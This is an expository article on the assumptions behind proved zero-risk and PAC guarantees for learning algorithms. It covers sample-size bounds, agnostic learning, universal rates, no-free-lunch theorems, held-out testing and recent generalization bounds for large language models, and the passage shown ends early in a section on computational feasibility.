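# Provable zero-risk claims for learning algorithms and the assumptions behind them

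## What a zero-risk claim says and what it assumes

A zero-risk claim is a proved statement that, under stated conditions, a learning algorithm's error, or the amount by which it exceeds the lowest attainable error, is zero or tends to zero. A learning algorithm takes past cases with their correct answers and returns a rule for answering new ones, such as whether an email is spam. The theory behind these claims goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, brought in computation by asking which rules a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps, and his definition of learnability is still the usual starting point.

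Every zero-risk claim is conditional. The error is as small as the theorem states if there are enough examples, the computation can finish, and the data come from the process that the proof describes. A proof can be correct and still not apply to a hospital or bank whose data break one of these conditions. Judging a claim therefore mostly means finding its conditions and comparing them with the case at hand.

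### Risk and the process that produces the data

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who had never eaten papaya before she arrived. She wants to predict which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness, using a sample she has already tried. The data generation process is the mechanism that produces the fruits and their tastes. In the simplest version, the fruits are drawn from a probability distribution, and a fixed but unknown function of colour and softness determines their taste. In a more general version, a joint distribution covers fruits and tastes, so two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. This distribution is the training distribution, P. The algorithm has access only to the sample, not to P.

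A loss is the penalty for one prediction. For yes/no labels the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, such as a baby's birth weight, it is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk of a rule h is its expected loss on a new case from P, which for yes/no labels is simply its error rate:

risk(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, for a new case x with label y drawn from P

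The empirical risk of h is its average loss on the m examples at hand:

empirical risk(h) = (number of examples that h gets wrong) / m

Zero-risk claims are about the risk, which nobody can compute without knowing P. The empirical risk can be computed from the sample alone, but it can differ greatly from the risk. Suppose that half of all papayas are tasty and that colour and softness vary continuously, so that no two fruits are exactly alike. A rule that repeats the recorded taste for any fruit in the sample and answers "not tasty" for every other fruit has zero empirical risk on every sample, but its risk is 1/2. This failure is called overfitting, and it is why zero training error does not imply zero risk.

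The standard remedy is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of rules the algorithm must choose from, before looking at the data. For example, experience with other fruit might suggest rectangles, rules that classify a papaya as tasty if its colour and softness each fall within a given range. Empirical risk minimization then returns a rule with the lowest empirical risk in the class.

Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 2*, a set of course slides by Shalev-Shwartz, gives the reason, which is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are infinitely many possible cases and no restriction on the true rule, then for every algorithm and every sample size there is some distribution and some true rule on which the algorithm probably does about as badly as random guessing. The proof spreads the probability evenly over a finite set of cases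 at least twice as large as the sample. The sample then leaves at least half of the set unseen, and with no restriction on the true rule, the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones.

The theorems fall into two families. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class makes no errors under P. The agnostic setting also allows problems where no such rule exists, either because the features do not determine the label or because they determine it by a rule outside the class.

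Counting the rules in a class is a poor way to measure its size, since many useful classes are infinite. Theorists instead use the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a rule of the form "yes if the number is below a" can give a single point either label, but given two points, it can never answer "no" to the smaller and "yes" to the larger. The class of these rules therefore has VC dimension 1, although it is infinite. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have 4. In these examples the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

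The VC dimension matters because if a class can label 2m points in every possible way, seeing the labels of m of them doesn't narrow down the labels of the other m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) restates the classical result that a class has finite VC dimension if and only if, for every required accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough whatever the distribution.

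### Four statements that pass for "zero risk"

Read literally, zero risk means that after some finite number of examples, the algorithm has found a rule that makes no errors. Hanneke notes the smallest case where this happens, a class of two rules that are exact opposites, so that one labelled example reveals which is true. Valiant gives a richer case, a procedure that always recovers a logical expression exactly, provided that each variable occurs in it only once. Instead of random examples, the procedure uses oracles, idealized sources that answer queries about the structure of the hidden expression. Valiant did not claim that such oracles were reasonable.

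A learner generally cannot guarantee exactly zero risk from random examples. Shalev-Shwartz proves this with two possible cases, one occurring with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The chance that m independent draws all miss the rare case is (1 − ε)^m, roughly e^(−εm). If ε is much smaller than 1/m, the sample will probably lack the rare case, and then nothing in the data indicates its label.

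If the probability of the rare case is fixed at one in a thousand, a large enough sample will almost certainly contain it, and the error is then exactly zero. But if the sample size is fixed first, there can always be a rarer case that the sample will probably miss. A claim of exactly zero error from random examples therefore has to rely on further knowledge, such as a lower limit on the probability of any case that can occur, or an unusual class like the pair of opposites.

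Valiant's own definition requires neither exactness nor certainty. He called a class of rules learnable if a single algorithm works for every true rule in the class, every distribution over the cases that rule labels yes, and every number h the user picks. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must return a rule that never labels a no case yes and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the yes cases. Its running time must be polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the true rule. With h = 100, the user has at least a 99% chance of getting a rule that misses at most 1% of the yes cases.

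Valiant had remarked that splitting h into two numbers would be more precise. Later authors did this and gave the idea its present name, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, a class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples m(ε, δ) that suffices for risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every distribution P and every true rule in the class. The smallest such number is the sample complexity. The examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a fresh draw from the same P.

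People often confuse ε with δ. The parameter ε limits the error rate on later cases, while δ limits the probability of drawing a training sample that leads to a higher error rate. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a newcomer may happen to try only bad ones, conclude that all papayas are bad, and then be wrong 70% of the time. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows such failures in up to one training run in twenty, and doesn't limit the error rate in those runs.

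The 1984 definition differs from the textbook one in two ways that can mislead a reader. First, Valiant's fraction 1/h is a share of the yes cases, whereas risk is a share of all cases. If one case in ten is a yes, missing 1% of the yes cases gives an error rate of 0.1%. Second, Valiant's definition includes running time, which the textbook's definition of PAC learnability leaves out. A reader told only that a class is "PAC learnable" may therefore not know whether the computation is feasible.

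A PAC guarantee covers every ε > 0, so it implies that the error tends to zero as the sample grows, and it bounds in advance how many examples each ε requires. Consistency is a weaker guarantee. An algorithm is consistent if, for each distribution, its risk tends to the lowest attainable risk as the sample grows, but the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution. When the lowest attainable risk is zero, consistency means that the error itself tends to zero.

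Consistency demands little, as an algorithm that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call Memorize shows. It stores the examples, answers with the majority label for any case it has stored, and gives a default answer for everything else. This is the overfitting rule from the papaya example. Yet whenever the possible cases can be listed one after another, even in an endless list, Memorize is consistent for every distribution over them, because a growing sample eventually covers nearly all of the probability. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the bad distribution is chosen after the sample size is fixed, because consistency allows the necessary sample size to depend on the distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add that one can make almost any learner consistent by running it, computing a bound on its risk, and switching to Memorize if the bound is too high. A proof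 of consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another, and it does not show whether a million examples are enough.

The last statement concerns excess risk and is the most likely to mislead, because excess risk can be zero while the risk itself is large. Excess risk is risk minus a benchmark, which is either the lowest risk attainable by any predictor on the distribution or the lowest risk within the hypothesis class. The first benchmark is the risk of the Bayes optimal predictor, which always predicts the more probable label given the features.

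Suppose the label of each case is the result of a fair coin toss that is independent of the features. Every rule is then wrong half the time, so the lowest attainable risk is 50% and every rule has zero excess risk. Someone could truthfully advertise a program that always answers "heads" as provably optimal, even though it uses no examples and has an error rate of 50%. More data and computation would not lower that rate, but better features might. If the features included a photograph of the landed coin, the lowest attainable risk would be zero. The lowest attainable risk therefore depends on which features were recorded as well as on the world.

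The claim can be even weaker when the benchmark is the best rule in the class. Agnostic PAC learning requires risk at most ε above the lowest in the class. If the best rule errs on 30% of cases, a guarantee with ε = 1% allows an error rate of up to 31%. If the class contains only one rule, that rule has zero excess risk over the class, even if it is wrong on every case.

### The assumptions in the wording of a theorem

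One of the simplest theorems in the field, from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, relies on all three kinds of assumption. In the statement below, |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm.

> Let H be a finite hypothesis class, choose ε and δ, and let m be at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε. Take any distribution P and any labelling function such that some rule in H has zero risk. Draw m i.i.d. examples from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that empirical risk minimization over H can return has risk at most ε.

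The sample-size assumption is the easiest to spot because it is an inequality, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. A smaller sample may still give a good rule, but this theorem does not guarantee one.

The assumption about computation is in the phrase "every rule that empirical risk minimization over H can return", which presupposes that someone has already found such a rule. The theorem sets no limit on how long the search may take, and for some classes the search is computationally infeasible even though a modest number of examples would be enough.

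The rest of the statement contains several assumptions about how the data are generated. "I.i.d." means that the examples don't influence one another and that their distribution doesn't change during data collection. The proof needs independence to multiply the probabilities of m separate draws. "Labelling function" means that the features determine the label and that no label is recorded wrongly. "Some rule in H has zero risk" is the realizability assumption. The class H comes first in the statement because the analyst must fix it before seeing the data. If the analyst instead studies the sample, picks a small class that fits it, and puts the size of that class into the formula, the theorem doesn't guarantee the resulting bound.

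The phrase "any distribution P" means that P can be any distribution, but the risk in the last line is the risk under the same P that produced the examples. Cases in use come from a deployment distribution, Q. If Q differs from P (a distribution shift), the theorem by itself gives no bound on the error rate in use.

### Questions to put to a claim

The order of the questions below matters. For instance, counting examples is of little use until we know whether the claim concerns risk or only excess risk.

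1. What is zero, or tends to zero: the risk, or the excess risk? If it is the excess risk, what is the benchmark, and how large is the benchmark's own error rate?
2. How many examples does the proof require for the ε and δ that the application needs, and how many are there?
3. Can anyone run the algorithm in the proof on a problem of this size? If engineers run a different program in its place, does the proof cover that program?
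4. Do the training data come from the process in the proof, with independent draws, one distribution, correct labels and, where the theorem needs it, a true rule inside the class?
5. How does Q differ from P, and what bound on the error rate is left after allowing for the difference?
6. If somebody offers a method that keeps the guarantee under distribution shift, which new assumption replaces the old one?
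7. What error rates have people measured on new data?

### A rule over 20 yes/no features

A small artificial problem is enough to try the questions on. Each case has 20 yes-or-no features. The true rule is a conjunction, which means it accepts a case if every condition in some set holds and rejects it otherwise. The rule might be "feature 3 is yes, feature 8 is yes and feature 15 is no", in which case the other 17 features are irrelevant. There are 40 possible conditions, two for each feature ("is yes" and "is no"), and the learner does not know which ones belong to the true rule. The examples are drawn i.i.d. from P, and the true rule labels each one "accepted" or "rejected". The hypothesis class is the set of all conjunctions, so the problem is realizable by construction.

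The elimination learner starts with all 40 conditions in its rule. This rule requires every feature to be both yes and no, so at first the learner rejects every case. It then goes through the accepted examples one at a time and deletes every condition that the example violates. It ignores rejected examples. At the end, it returns the rule made up of the remaining conditions.

In an example with three features, the true rule is "feature 1 is yes and feature 3 is no", and the first accepted example is yes, yes, no. It violates "1 is no", "2 is no" and "3 is yes", so the learner deletes those three conditions. This leaves "1 is yes, 2 is yes, 3 is no", which has one condition too many. If a later accepted example is yes, no, no, it violates "2 is yes", and the learner deletes that condition too, which makes the rule correct. If no such example appears, the learner keeps the extra condition and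 wrongly rejects every new case that is yes, no, no.

The learner never deletes a condition that belongs to the true rule, because every accepted example satisfies all of that rule's conditions. Its rule is therefore always at least as strict as the true one, and its only possible errors are wrongful rejections, caused by surplus conditions that no accepted example has yet removed. This is the one-sided error in Valiant's definition, and the learner is the simplest case of a procedure in his paper. The full procedure handles rules in which each condition may be a choice among up to k alternatives ("feature 2 is yes or feature 5 is no"); plain conjunctions are the case k = 1. The final rule also labels every training example correctly, so the learner carries out empirical risk minimization and the theorem about finite classes applies to it. The learner finds this rule by keeping what the accepted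 examples have in common, without testing conjunctions one by one, which *Classification (Categorization)*, another set of teaching slides, describes as intractable for almost any practical problem.

Riddle (1999) describes the same idea in lecture notes under the name Find-S. According to the notes, the learner may ignore rejected examples only if the class contains the true rule and the training data contain no errors, which the notes call a "Big If". The learner cannot recover if either assumption fails. For example, if a clerk marks a case as accepted when the true rule rejects it, the case violates at least one true condition. The learner deletes that condition, and no later example can restore it. The learner can then accept cases that it should reject, which is the one kind of error that the proof had excluded.

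## How many examples the claim needs

The theorem about finite classes requires at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples. This number grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically with |H| and 1/δ, so reducing the error bound ε generally takes more additional examples than reducing the failure probability δ by the same factor.

### Counting the bad rules

Call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all m independent examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can go wrong only if at least one bad rule fits the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad rules, so

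P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ |H| · e^(−εm)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the realizable setting, the true rule always fits the sample, so empirical risk minimization returns a rule that also fits it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample has risk at most ε.

In the running example, a conjunction can require each of the 20 features to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. The rule that rejects everything adds one more, which doesn't affect the figures below. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is only 21.97. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 26,578 examples, and for ε = 10^-6 it gives about 26.6 million.

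The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with class size and with 1/δ. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement from 26,578 to 35,788. A 21st feature triples the number of rules but adds only about 1,100 examples. Accuracy has a much larger effect, since every tenfold cut in ε multiplies the requirement by ten.

The formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer examples might do. The union bound adds up the bad rules' chances of survival as if no two of them ever survived together, although similar rules usually do. To see how much slack there is, we need a lower bound, a number of examples below which no algorithm can keep the promise. Hanneke quotes two from 1989, which together give

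m ≥ the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ)

where d is the VC dimension, ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100. Conjunctions over 20 features have VC dimension 20. They can label 20 points in every possible way if each point has a "no" in a different feature and "yes" everywhere else, because requiring "yes" in some of the features rejects exactly the matching points. The two expressions then come to about 594 and about 4,600. The larger is roughly the number of draws that gives a 99% chance of meeting a case that occurs once in a thousand. The true sample complexity of the example therefore lies somewhere between 4,600 and 26,578. If a vendor promised the same ε and δ for every distribution after 2,000 examples, the promise would be false, or it would rest on some unstated knowledge about the distribution.

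An infinite class needs a different upper bound, because ln|H| is then infinite. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, restates the classical one with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all m examples has

risk ≤ 2 · (d · log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / m

where e is 2.718. The quantity (2em/d)^d takes over the role of |H|. It limits the number of different ways in which the class can label 2m points, namely the sample and an imaginary second sample of the same size that the proof uses for comparison. In the running example this bound asks for about 718,000 examples, 27 times as many as the finite-class bound. Both theorems are correct and both apply, so a large required sample may say more about the chosen theorem than about the problem.

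The classical bound grows like (d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about ln(1/ε). Hanneke closed this gap by constructing a learner that needs only

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, up to a constant factor. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant. His learner takes a majority vote among many rules, each of which fits a different, overlapping part of the sample. According to Høgsgaard, the voting matters. For some classes, any learner that returns a single rule from the class needs the extra logarithm, whereas a vote need not itself belong to the class. With 26,578 examples, Hanneke's vote would involve about 3,200 rules. A simpler scheme that Høgsgaard describes, bagging, trains each voter on a random resample of the data and would need about 280.

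The optimal rate is of limited use for choosing a sample size, because it holds only up to a constant factor, which may be large. It also adds little in the running example, where ln|H| is 22 and d is 20, so the plain finite-class bound already has the optimal form.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

Everything so far relies on realizability, which lets the learner eliminate a rule after a single mistake. In the agnostic setting every rule may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. The error rate measured on m random examples typically differs from the true rate by on the order of 1/√m, so halving that gap takes four times as many examples.

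Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For a single rule fixed in advance, the probability that its empirical risk differs from its risk by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Applying the union bound to all |H| rules shows that

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2t²)

examples bring every empirical risk within t of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule with the lowest empirical risk can then look up to t better than it is, while the best rule in the class looks up to t worse. The learner's choice therefore has excess risk of at most 2t over the class.

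With t = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the running example needs about 13.6 million examples for an excess risk of at most 0.002. In the realizable setting, 13,289 examples guarantee a risk of at most 0.002. The table makes the same comparison for other tolerances, always with δ = 0.01.

| Tolerated amount | Examples if a perfect rule is in the class (risk) | Examples without that assumption (excess risk) |
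|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,658 | 545,000 |
| 0.002 | 13,289 | 13.6 million |
| 0.001 | 26,578 | 54.5 million |
| 0.000001 | 26.6 million | 54.5 trillion |

The right-hand column also gives a weaker guarantee, because excess risk is added to the error of the best rule. Anyone who quotes a number from the middle column should give a reason to believe that the class contains a perfect rule.

In an intermediate case, the features determine the label, but by a rule outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this reduces the number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of cases on which two of its rules disagree. If K is finite, the number needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², apart from logarithms, because a learner can memorize the label of every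 case it has seen, leaving only the unseen cases uncertain. The paper's upper bound has a leading term of K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε. In the running example, K is 2^20, about a million, since "accept everything" and "reject everything" disagree on every case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then about 750/ε, compared with 20/ε² for the general agnostic bound, so it is smaller when ε is below roughly 0.03.

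This does not help with many familiar classes. For example, two classifiers with different cut-off points on a number line label infinitely many numbers differently, so K is infinite. The number of examples needed is then at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε², even though every label is deterministic.

### Sample sizes that depend on the unknown distribution

The upper bounds above are uniform, as PAC learning requires. Other theorems, like proofs of consistency, let the number of examples depend on the distribution. The difference can hide in the position of the words "for every":

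- Uniform: for every ε and δ there is a number m such that, for every P, m examples are enough.
- Universal: for every P there are constants C and c such that the expected error after n examples is at most C · R(cn), where R is a rate that falls to zero.

A user can look up m in the uniform statement before collecting any data, but would have to know P to find C and c in the universal one.

The rare case from the no-exact-zero argument shows how much more slowly a uniform bound can fall than the individual learning curves it covers. Suppose a case occurs with probability p and the learner mislabels it until it appears in the sample. The expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)^n. For each fixed p this falls exponentially, and with p = 0.01 it is below one in a million after 1,000 examples. But a uniform bound has to cover the worst p for each n, which is about 1/n and gives an expected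 error of about 0.37/n, so even the best uniform bound falls only like 1/n.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows that exactly three universal rates are possible in the realizable setting: exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow. The result excludes trivial classes with fewer than three rules.

Every finite class has an exponential rate, including the conjunctions of the running example. Cut-off rules on the number line, which answer "yes" from some number a upwards, have the rate 1/n. After n examples, a could still lie anywhere between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", and for a smooth distribution the probability that a new case falls in that gap is of order 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues connect this difference in rates to a guessing game in which an opponent picks the cases. With cut-off rules, the opponent can forever pick points inside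 the remaining gap, where both answers are still possible. In a finite class, the opponent eventually runs out of such points.

Learning can be arbitrarily slow when the class contains all measurable rules. Under mild conditions, there is an algorithm whose expected error tends to zero for every realizable distribution over this class. But for any algorithm and any function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the expected error is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. For example, R(n) could be 1/log₁₀(n), which is still about 17% at a million examples and reaches 1% only at 10^100. No table of sample sizes can therefore be right for all distributions.

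An exponential rate does not supply a usable sample size either. Suppose the possible cases come in numbered batches, with k cases in batch k, and the true rule answers "yes" to some subset of one batch and "no" to everything else. A learner can answer "no" until it sees its first "yes" example. That example identifies the batch and leaves finitely many possible rules, so the learner's error falls exponentially for every distribution. But the batch may contain ten cases or ten billion, so no single sample size is enough for every batch. A developer could therefore truthfully claim "exponentially fast learning for every distribution" even though the class has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable.

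### Exactly zero error in a finite class

Finite classes have an exponential rate because the learner can reach an error of exactly zero. Under a given P, let s be the smallest positive risk of any rule in the class, which is bounded away from zero because there are finitely many rules. By the same union bound, the probability that any rule with positive risk fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − s)^n. Once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/s, every rule that fits the sample has zero risk, with probability at least 1 − δ.

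Suppose that all 2^20 cases in the running example are equally likely and that the true rule has three conditions, so it accepts one case in eight. The hardest wrong rule to eliminate has one extra condition and wrongly rejects half of those accepted cases. This makes s equal to 1/16, and 426 examples are enough for exactly zero error with 99% probability.

Analyzing the elimination learner directly gives an even smaller number. The first accepted example removes the opposites of the three true conditions, so the only surplus conditions that can remain are the 34 about the 17 irrelevant features. A random example removes a given one of these with probability 1/16, because the example must be accepted and violate the condition. The chance that any of the 34 survives n examples is at most 34 · (15/16)^n, which drops below 1% at n = 126. So 126 examples give exactly zero error with probability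 above 99%, while the uniform bound required 26,578 just to get the error below one in a thousand.

This works because the distribution is favourable. If accepted cases with a "no" in feature 7 occurred only once in a million draws, the learner would need about 4.6 million examples for a 99% chance of deleting the condition "feature 7 is yes". Until it deleted that condition, its error would be above zero, though possibly only one in a million.

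A guarantee of exactly zero therefore needs a known lower limit on s. If we know that all 2^20 cases are equally likely, but not how many conditions the true rule has, we can say only that s is at least 1/2^20. The formula then gives about 27.9 million examples, more than 26 times the number of different cases.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The finite-class bound grows with ln|H|, so it is largest when H contains every possible rule. The 2^20 cases of the running example can be labeled in 2^(2^20) ways, and the bound then requires about 727 million examples at ε = 0.001. A learner with that many random draws would almost certainly have seen every case and could look up the answers.

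A better algorithm cannot get around this. The no-free-lunch theorem in the previous section shows that every algorithm does badly on some true rule, and a version that David Wolpert published in 1996 gives the average error over all possible true rules. If the set of possible cases is finite and every true rule has equal weight, any learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2 on the cases outside the training sample. An algorithm that deliberately picks the rule that fits the training data worst has the same average error as one that picks the rule that fits best.

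In the running example, a learner that has seen 26,578 different cases has not seen the other 1,021,998. Averaged over all labellings, its error on a random case is 48.7%. The finite-class theorem gave a bound of at most 0.1% for a sample of the same size. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the true rule is one of 3^20 conjunctions.

The theorem rules out any method with a guaranteed sample size that works whatever the true rule is. It covers classes that contain every labelling, so a large enough neural network's ability to represent almost any function cannot explain why it generalizes, although people often argue that it does. The theorem does not show that all algorithms are equally good in practice, because it weights every labelling equally, and most labellings are random noise unlike any problem people try to solve.

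### Confirming a small error on held-out cases

Suppose we test a trained rule on n independent cases that played no part in its training. If the rule's error rate is ε, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives ε ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n tests with no failures. A thousand such tests give a limit of 0.3%, and it takes about 3 million to bring the limit down to one in a million.

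The calculation is the finite-class bound with a single rule in the class, so it requires far fewer examples. Testing one fixed rule to an error rate of one in a million takes about 4.6 million cases at 99% confidence, compared with 26.6 million for learning a conjunction to the same accuracy. Testing also doesn't require realizability or a hypothesis class. It still assumes independent tests and correct labels, and the result holds only for the distribution the test cases came from.

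The 95% means that a rule with an error rate above 3/n would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a rule which passed is good also depends on how many bad rules people submit for testing, so it may not be 95%.

The limit is fragile in several ways:

- One failure in n tests raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so confirming one in a million would then take about 4.7 million tests.
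- If the reference labels are wrong once in a thousand cases, a perfect rule will show about 3,000 apparent failures in 3 million tests. The labels have to be more reliable than the error rate under test.
- If an engineer tries 100 rules on the same test set and keeps one that made no mistakes, the union bound applies again and the limit becomes ln(100 · 20)/n, or about 7.6/n. If the engineer also adjusts the rules after looking at their failures, the number of rules in play may be impossible to count.

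A held-out test evaluates one fitted model, whereas a zero-risk theorem concerns the algorithm that produced it. Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the two in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. The risk of a fitted model is its expected loss on a new case. The risk of an algorithm at sample size n is the average risk of the models it produces, taken over all possible training samples of size n. An algorithm may usually return an excellent model and occasionally a terrible one, and testing one excellent model won't reveal this.

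Luo and Barber consider black-box tests, which may run the algorithm on any real or simulated data sets but may not use knowledge of how it works inside. They prove that no such test can reveal much about the algorithm's risk unless the number of available data points N is many times larger than n. Testing a single fitted model needs only a reasonable number of held-out cases.

Their result bears on cross-validation, the usual way to evaluate an algorithm. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. The total N is only about 1.1 times the training size n, far from "many times larger". Luo and Barber also consider stable algorithms, for which small changes in the training data barely alter the model. They find that stability doesn't help unless it is so strong that the fitted model is practically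 the same for every training sample. They prove similar limits for deciding which of two algorithms is better.

In the running example, the guarantee allows a bad training sample with probability δ = 0.01. Confirming that figure by experiment at 95% confidence would take about 299 independent training samples with no failures. At 26,578 examples each, that is 7.9 million examples, not counting the cases needed to test each learned rule. A proof can cover all these training runs at once because it uses knowledge of how the learner works, which a black-box test cannot use. For practical purposes, a held-out test is enough if a company trains one model and leaves it unchanged, but a company that retrains every month relies on the algorithm, since last month's test is little evidence about the next model.

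### Bounds for large language models

For large neural networks the classical bounds are usually vacuous, which means that they promise nothing beyond what random guessing would achieve. Recent work gets further by changing how the union bound shares out δ. In the derivation above, every rule received an equal share, δ/|H|. One can instead fix a weight P(h) for each rule before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and give rule h the share δ · P(h). With Hoeffding's inequality, the gap between risk and empirical risk is then at most

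Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where Δ is the range of the loss. If short descriptions get large weights, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the model's compressed description, and a model that compresses well gets a tight bound even if it belongs to an enormous class.

The compression condition is hard to meet. A network with 4 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 64 billion bits to describe. With about 456,000 training questions, the formula gives a gap of about 220, which is useless as a bound because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore compress the model heavily and prove the bound for the compressed version. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a bound need not hold for the original model. One earlier result, for example, covers a version of the language model LLaMA2 with two bits per parameter,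 not the released model.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the log loss, which language models minimize in their initial training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token.

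The researchers evaluated their bound on the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because its compression failed. In a worked estimate with typical values, the bound is at most 1.8 nats above a training loss of about 2 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to guessing among about 45. The bound is therefore far better than chance but still loose. Its largest term is the length of the model's description, in bits per training token, multiplied by the loss of random guessing.

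Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the i.i.d. assumption fails. Finzi and colleagues avoid the assumption by bounding what the model's prediction error would be if the next token were drawn afresh in each context of the training text. The bound doesn't cover new documents or the truth of what the model writes. It applies to a version of the model with fewer bits per parameter and slightly smoothed predictions.

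A "non-vacuous" bound can be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and the measured loss is 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds use a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

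Task accuracy is closer to what users care about, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound it directly in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on problems whose answers a program can check, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into database queries. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate it while changing very few numbers in the base model, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. Only the student's changes count towards the description length, since the base model was fixed in advance. For mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the penalty for moving from training questions to new ones was 7 to 8%, which by the formula corresponds to a description of roughly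 one kilobyte.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds a second source of chance. Zhu and colleagues treat the answer as a fixed function of the question, the model and a list of random numbers whose distribution doesn't depend on the model, so the same kind of union bound covers both sources.

With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51%, depending on the task, and is within 6 to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. The student retains 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The bound applies to the student's answers to new questions from the training distribution, not to the teacher's. With the same gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy, even if a student answered every training question correctly, the bound would allow an error rate of 6 to 11%, which is far from zero.

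A held-out test would give a tighter result for the same model. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 fresh questions from the same distribution give a lower bound on accuracy about 2 percentage points below the measured value, also with δ = 0.05. The bound from training data needs no held-out questions, but it includes a penalty for every bit that training wrote into the model.

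## Whether the learner in the proof can be run

The sample sizes in the previous section are useful only if somebody can run the learner. For conjunctions over 20 features, even testing every rule is practical, since a computer that tests a billion rules per second gets through all 3.5 billion in a few seconds. The theorem also applies with 100 features. The finite-class bound rises from 26,578 examples to only about 114,500 (still with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01), but the number of rules rises to 3^100, about 5 × 10^47. A machine that tested a billion billion rules per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, roughly a trillion times the age of the universe.

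### Steps that a proof treats as free

The most common instruction of this kind is "choose the rule with the least empirical risk", which the finite-class theorem assumes the learner can follow. Other proofs assume an optimization oracle, an imaginary subroutine that returns the best rule for any data set in a single step. These proofs measure running time in calls to the oracle, so an algorithm that makes a thousand calls counts as efficient even if no computer could carry out any of them.

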